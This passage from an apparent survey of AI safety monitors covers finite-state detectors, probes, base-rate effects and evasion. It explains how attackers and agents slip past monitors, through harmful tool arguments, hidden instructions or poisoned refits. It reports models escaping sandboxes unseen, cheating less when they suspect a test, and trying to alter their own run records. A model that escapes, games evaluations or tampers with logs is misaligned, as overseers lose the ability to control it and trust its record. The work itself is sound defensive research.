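ReGA learns to recognise harm from labelled examples. Each of its states contains about 20 examples on average, so one wrong label changes a typical state's safety score by about 0.05, and a few random mistakes do little damage. A systematic bias, such as a writing style that the harmful examples share, does more damage. The classifiers trained on agent logs mostly had labels for task success, not for harm.

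A detector can also start from a description of harm, without labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose individual neurons according to what makes them fire and how they affect the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

Text trees rely on a program or another language model to judge each text, so their bounds are guaranteed only for that judge's verdicts. For example, if a polite refusal has a probability of 0.3 and the judge mistakes it for a harmful answer, the tree will wrongly count that 0.3 as proven risk.

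Wrong predicates damage a guarantee most. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) present TRAC, a family of monitors for rules about the order of events. A labeler, which can be a language model, decides which facts are true at each step, and TRAC checks the rule against those facts. They prove that TRAC's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are always correct if the labeler makes no mistakes and leaves out no relevant fact.

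Real labelers make mistakes. In a text-based cooking game and a simulated science laboratory, most of the language models that Alamdari and colleagues tested labeled 98% or 99% of facts correctly. If errors were independent, a labeler with 98% accuracy would get 50 facts in a row right only 36% of the time. Many errors wouldn't affect the verdict, but a single one can leave a monitor permanently in its "violated" state. Alamdari's team therefore uses a version that resets after each verdict.

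In a third environment, where trucks deliver packages, accuracy was only 77% to 79% for all six models, from a small Qwen model to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since a much stronger model did no better, the labeling task itself is probably the difficulty. One possible reason is that the labeling prompt asks about a single action, while a fact such as whether a loading area is free depends on earlier actions.

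### Detectors without states

A linear probe is about the simplest detector that uses activations. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. It has no abstract states or transitions.

Probes can run on very little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes linear and small neural-network probes for Google's language models. These probes outperformed language-model classifiers with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, because they reuse activations that the deployed model has already computed. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), Oldfield, Torr and colleagues start with a linear probe and add more complex terms only when an input is hard to classify. On four language models with up to 30 billion parameters, their classifiers matched or beat small neural networks of the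 same size.

The error rates depend heavily on the test. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that linear probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also didn't suit another.

Activations may add little when the evidence is already in the text. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares linear probes with sentence-embedding classifiers trained on the same examples. The probes' AUROC was only 0.015 higher, and at the same false-alarm rate they caught slightly fewer harmful prompts. Their AUROC was 0.060 higher than that of a classifier based on word frequencies.

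The same study used the language models' own refusals as a detector. On reworded prompts, the typical model refused 32% of harmful requests and 4.5% of harmless ones. Latent Guard, a published monitor that detects harmful requests from a model's activations, caught 23% at the same false-alarm rate. It did worse than refusals on 13 models and better on none. ReGA's 87% comes from easier prompts, so it doesn't show that ReGA would do better on the reworded ones.

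A language model can also judge a conversation after it has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then states whether the conversation may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives. It takes little extra computation because the system has already processed and stored the conversation. These rates measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that both miss.

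The test of ReGA's separate scores left it unclear what its Markov chain would add to such detectors. On Mistral, Wei and colleagues found that the transitions alone scored 0.943 and the states alone 0.914, so the path through the activations may well contain useful information. But a detector can use several tokens without a state machine. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe that scores the text as the model writes it. Its training reduces false alarms from isolated high scores and favours consistent evidence of harm. ReGA's only published comparison with a trained classifier used a small one with little training, so there is no good evidence yet that 32 states and a transition table beat a well-trained probe.

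The strongest reason to monitor activations is that some problems may never appear in the text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor by reading its output. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The tests of boxes, LUNA and ReGA did not cover concealed reasoning.

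### Where keeping track of the past helps

A state machine has a clearer advantage when a rule concerns the order of events. For example, a detector that receives only a "read" call cannot apply the login rule. A language model could check the whole log instead, but Alamdari and colleagues found that such checks become unreliable as logs and rules get more complex.

TRAC rewrites the rule after each step so that only the unfinished part remains. For example, if the agent must pick something up and later put it down, the rule that remains after the pickup is "eventually put it down". This remainder serves the same purpose as an automaton's state, because it contains everything about the past that still matters. It is easy to read, and an engineer can add another rule without rebuilding an automaton.

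Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language models that judged the complete logs. Even with a small language model as its labeler, TRAC found violations more accurately than the largest models did as judges. Giving the judges a correct list of facts for every step didn't reliably help, so their main difficulty was reasoning about the order of events.

The comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because TRAC with perfect labels also supplied the correct answers. In a simpler test that avoids this problem, the researchers generated logs of random events and asked language models whether event B occurred at any point after event A. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps on this rule, but they too got worse when the rule branched into 16 possible sequences.

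The listed models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tested models also had no tools. A current language model could write a short program to check the log, but that program would itself be a small state machine or something equivalent.

### Predicting by sampling the next steps

TRAC can also predict violations without a learned Markov chain. Before each step, it samples several possible continuations from the agent's language model and checks each against the rule. If two out of ten break it, the estimated risk is 20%. The monitor intervenes when the estimate reaches a threshold.

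In the experiments, TRAC looked three steps ahead and used three kinds of intervention:

- It drew five candidate outputs and kept the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It added the unfinished part of the rule to the prompt and told the agent to comply.
- It replaced the agent's output with one from a copy of the model whose only instruction was to follow the rules.

At least one of these methods reduced violations for every combination of language model and environment, without a significant loss of task performance. Each method had 40 runs per environment. The researchers chose language models capable enough for the tasks but prone to breaking rules fairly often, so the benefit for a more reliable agent could be smaller.

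Sampling avoids two weaknesses of ProbGuard. Each continuation starts from the agent's full history, so the prediction doesn't depend on the Markov assumption. If the agent has just read a warning, the warning is part of that history and can affect the prediction.

Sampling needs far more computation while the agent runs. ProbGuard looks up a stored probability in a few milliseconds. Estimating the risk over the next three steps to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 sampled continuations, or 555 model outputs for every step the agent takes. A few samples need much less computation but will usually miss unlikely events. If the risk is 1%, ten samples contain no violation 90% of the time.

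The published algorithm also gives the agent no new observations during the sampled steps, so it can predict what the agent is already inclined to do, but not how the agent will react to an unexpected tool result.

### When harm is rare

When harmful inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it wrongly rejects few harmless inputs. At its accuracy threshold, ReGA detected 87% of harmful inputs and wrongly rejected 3% of natural ones. If it screened a million prompts at these rates, 1,000 of them harmful, it would flag 870 of the harmful prompts and 29,970 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 870 of its 30,840 alarms, or 2.8%, would be correct.

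| Share of prompts that are harmful | Correct alarms per million prompts | False alarms per million prompts | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 87,000 | 27,000 | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,700 | 29,700 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 870 | 29,970 | 2.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 87 | 29,997 | 0.3% |

If one in 1,000 inputs is harmful, ReGA's lenient threshold, with 83% detection and 1% false alarms, raises the share of alarms that are correct to only 7.7%. For half of the alarms to be correct with 87% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.087%. Testing such a low rate takes a lot of data. Wei and colleagues used at most 1,000 inputs from each dataset, and even a test with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless inputs shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%.

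A monitor with these error rates shouldn't refuse requests on its own, because out of a million prompts it would block about 30,000 harmless ones to stop 870 harmful ones. It can still be a good first stage, since it narrows the million prompts to 30,840, and the share of harmful prompts among those is 28 times higher. Based on Wei and colleagues' timings, asking the language model to judge all million prompts would take 794 hours of computation. Running ReGA on all of them and the judge only on those it flags would take about 27 hours.

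How well this works depends on whether the two stages make the same mistakes. Suppose the second stage detects 90% of the harmful prompts it receives. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, 72% of the final alarms are correct. But harmless prompts that set off the first stage often sound harmful, so the second may wrongly flag them too. If it flags 20% of them, only 12% of the final alarms are correct. An engineer therefore has to test the second stage on prompts that the first one flagged, because its error rate on ordinary prompts is a poor predictor of its error rate on flagged ones.

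The first stage also limits what the whole system can catch. In this example, 130 harmful prompts never reach the second stage. A first stage should therefore use a stricter threshold than a monitor that acts alone, since an extra false alarm only leads to one more check. The Gemini probe system uses two thresholds. It acts directly on very high and very low scores and passes the uncertain cases in between to a language model. When it passed on 8% of cases, its error rate was lower than that of either detector alone, though the error bars were wide.

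Alarms are also more useful in combination. If someone sends 50 harmless prompts and each has an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, the expected number of alarms is 1.5, and the chance of ten or more is about two in a million. Someone who sends 50 harmful prompts would set off about 43. A company could review accounts with many alarms and ignore isolated alarms. But the errors won't be fully independent, because a crime novelist or a security researcher may set off the same false alarm every day.

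Exact rules about tool calls largely avoid this problem. If the login monitor receives the correct sequence of calls, every alarm means the agent has broken the rule, even if violations occur only once in a million runs.

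## Evasion and changed conditions

Those calculations treat harmful prompts as a random sample, so a monitor with an 87% detection rate catches 87% of them. But attackers don't choose prompts at random, and someone who finds one that passes can keep using it. The monitor's average detection rate doesn't predict how often it will catch that attack.

### One score for many situations

Finite models are vulnerable because each abstract state groups many situations. Suppose an engineer samples 1,000 inputs from one state and finds that 999 are safe. ReGA, the monitor built by Wei and colleagues, would give this state a safety score of 0.999. That score is accurate for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples. But an adversary needs only the one unsafe input and can send it every time, so that all of the adversary's inputs are unsafe.

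Collecting more samples makes the average more precise but does not change this. Too few samples can hide the problem altogether. If one in 10,000 of the state's inputs is harmful, a sample of 1,000 contains no harmful input about 90% of the time, and the state then gets a perfect score.

Suppose an abstract state contains 1,000 inputs, one of which is harmful. A sound model has to classify the whole state as unsafe, so a monitor built on it catches the harmful input but also raises false alarms for the other 999. Splitting the state with another predicate would remove the false alarms, but the engineer has to know what distinguishes the harmful input from the rest.

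Grouping is harmless when every member of a state deserves the same verdict. The login automaton puts infinitely many call sequences into the state In, and reading a record is allowed after any of them, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing one over another. Cho and colleagues prove that merging kinds of step never adds information about whether a run will fail, and that it loses none only if the merged steps have the same failure rate. Their result concerns averages, so equal failure rates are not enough against an attacker. Two steps that fail equally often in the logs can offer very different opportunities for harm.

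### Harmful activations in ordinary states

ReGA scores a prompt using only the last three states. With 32 states there are 32³ = 32,768 possible paths, so ReGA can give at most 32,768 different scores. A harmful prompt that ends on the same path as a harmless one gets the same verdict. This already happens without a targeted attack, since ReGA missed about two-thirds of harmful prompts with standard disguises.

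ReGA offers no guarantee, whereas box monitors have one that still holds under attack. However, it guards against false alarms and does not help detect attacks. The monitor described by Cheng is certain to accept any input close enough to a training input, even if an attacker altered the input and the network mishandles it.

Finer states do not necessarily help. Cheng also describes a monitor that divides each neuron's values into four intervals and stores the combinations seen in training. If a small change in the input could move a neuron's value across a boundary, the monitor has to accept both intervals. If this is true of 40 neurons, a single training image makes the monitor accept 2^40 (about a trillion) combinations.

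When a box is combined with a proof about the rest of the network, the guarantee holds even against an attacker, because the proof covers every activation in the box.

### Normal steps with harmful arguments

The state machines that Cho and colleagues build from logs keep the name of each tool and discard its arguments. The sequence "search, read, send" looks the same whether the agent sends a report to a colleague or a customer database to a stranger. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial run can pass if it preserves the statistics of adjacent steps.

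Depending on the dataset, the machines rejected 77% to 100% of test runs in which one step was replaced, added or swapped with its neighbour. Those rates are averages over many edits, and an attacker would use an edit that the machine accepts. A run with harmful arguments may be accepted without any edits. An attack doesn't change the machine's soundness for the recorded sequences, but that soundness has no bearing on harm.

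The certified filter can cover a tool's arguments if the engineer includes them in the action types. Baheri and Wei allow an action type to combine a tool's name with a class of arguments, such as "send inside the company" or "send outside the company". The guarantee then holds even if an attacker chooses the recipient. If nothing records the recipient, the certificate no longer applies.

### Instructions that change the agent's habits

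A Markov chain learned from an agent's runs describes what that agent usually does. In ProbGuard's stove example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off has a 31/184 (about 17%) chance of turning it on at the next step. This probability depends on the language model and on the tasks in the recorded runs. An instruction hidden in a file or web page can change what the agent does next without changing any predicate, so the monitor keeps using the old probability.

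Suppose an office agent leaks a private file in 1% of the recorded runs in which it opens one. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor raises no alarm, because it computes a 0.99 probability of staying safe. A hidden instruction as effective as the one against the 7B model in Baheri and Wei's file system would raise the true risk to about 80%. The monitor would still compute 1%, and a PAC guarantee would not cover the change.

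The ProbGuard paper calls its monitor "policy-agnostic", meaning that the method can learn a chain from any kind of agent. But a chain learned from one agent may not be valid for another, or for the same agent after an attack.

The chain's structure holds up better than its probabilities when conditions change. With smoothing, the chain contains every step that the expert considers possible. An engineer could ignore the probabilities and raise an alarm wherever a path to the unsafe state exists. If the expert's list of steps is complete, no hidden instruction can evade that alarm, but it would never stop, because such a path exists even from a kitchen with the stove off.

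The certified filter's guarantee does survive a hidden instruction, because it already allows for the most dangerous permitted action.

### Attackers who adapt, and filters that are too weak

Attackers have evaded learned monitors by optimising against them. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 missed at most 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests, but up to 23% after such optimisation. That monitor was a language model, not a finite model. ReGA's results on disguised prompts don't show how well it would withstand such optimisation, because nobody designed those disguises to defeat ReGA.

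Filters much weaker than the model they monitor also have theoretical limits. Ball and Gluch (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish all harmful prompts from harmless ones. The result does not establish that any particular deployed model is one of these. It also does not rule out filters on actions, which can block a forbidden deletion without recognising the prompt that caused it.

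### Change without an attacker

Ordinary changes can also make a finite model out of date. The table gives the likely effect of three common ones.

| Finite model | New language model | New tool | New kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes and chains over activations | engineers must rebuild them from new activations | still run, but nobody has tested them on the tool's output | may raise more false alarms |
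| Chain learned from an agent's runs | needs fresh runs | may need new predicates as well as fresh runs | probabilities may be wrong |
| State machine built from logs | mostly still fits, but signs of failure transfer less well | has no state for the tool | may lack the new orders of steps |
| Certified filter | certificate still holds | needs a new action type and a new certificate | certificate holds if calls have the same effects and the time limit is the same |

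Baheri and Wei say their certificate remains valid after a change of language model only if the environment, interface, permissions, abstraction and definition of harm stay the same. A company may change its permissions or tools as often as its model, so the certificate still needs maintenance.

A new language model can also be better at avoiding a monitor. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

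*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study from 凤凰网科技, describes a test in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes made up at most about 16% of all episodes. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different. Still, the miss rate measured on one model is evidently a poor predictor of the miss rate on the next.

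### Logs from agents that suspect a test

Engineers often collect runs in a simulator or test environment because they can't let an agent cause real harm. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way when it is deployed. In one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes, as 凤凰网科技 reports. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

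A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. In Anthropic's own audits, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

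A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports how often Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task designed to tempt it. The rate was 34% normally and 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work is very tentative, according to peralice, and most tests are not labelled so plainly. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task that had an exploitable flaw but was not designed to tempt it.

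Suppose an engineer learned a chain from 185 runs with that line in the prompt, and the agent later ran without the line. The chain would estimate the risk of cheating at about 7%, with a PAC margin of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The true rate of 34% is twice the upper limit of 17%. The agent's belief that it is in a test can also last for a whole run without affecting any predicate, which would violate the Markov assumption.

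The certified filter avoids this problem because it uses logs only to learn what the tools do. But the tools must behave in the logs as they do in deployment, and a simulated file system may not fail in the same ways as a real one.

### What engineers can do

One response is to assume the worst about anything the logs don't cover, as Baheri and Wei do. This protects against new actions, but not against familiar actions used in a new way. For example, if the logs contain thousands of harmless messages to colleagues and the model's "send" action doesn't distinguish between recipients, the monitor will rate a message to a stranger as equally safe.

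Cheng uses perturbation bounds to prevent false alarms, but they could in principle make evasion harder. A monitor could raise an alarm if any activation within a certain distance of the new one belongs to a harmful state. An attacker could then no longer evade the monitor by moving an activation just across a boundary. But harmless inputs near the boundary would also set off alarms, and rewording a prompt may move its activation much further than the bound.

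Some models are easy to refit on new logs. Cho and colleagues can update their machine's estimates as new runs arrive, without rebuilding it. But the estimates can adapt slowly if the old data is kept. Suppose a risky step followed 1% of 10,000 old visits to a state and now follows 20% of visits. After 1,000 new visits, the combined estimate is only about 2.7%. Discarding the old data corrects the estimate sooner but leaves a much smaller sample.

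Refitting can also cause the model to classify harmful behaviour as normal. Cho and colleagues' construction deletes most transitions that occur only once, so a harmful step that occurs twice before anyone notices can become part of the model's normal behaviour. Someone therefore has to review new runs before adding them to the model. The agent must also be unable to alter the logs. 凤凰网科技 reports that agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to alter their own run records, although their reasoning remained transparent in those cases.

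Keeping separate data for certification prevents a different error. If an engineer tries many designs and keeps the one with the best score, that score will partly reflect luck. For example, if 180 independent detectors all guessed at random on 164 programs, half of them faulty, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.62. On fresh data, its AUROC would be about 0.5. Baheri and Wei recommend separate logs for development and certification for a similar reason. But if both sets come from the same test environment, neither will reflect a change in behaviour after deployment.

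Engineers can also combine monitors that use different evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model monitors that work alongside traditional security and network monitoring. If three monitors each miss 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of attacks. But false alarms add up, so if each monitor flags 3% of harmless inputs, at least one would flag 8.7% of them.

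An attacker has no reason to make the monitors' errors independent, and needs only one harmful input that passes all three. Three monitors that read the same text may all miss many of the same harmful inputs. A monitor on activations and an exact rule about tool calls are less likely to do so. The rule also limits the damage when every other monitor fails, but only for the actions it covers.
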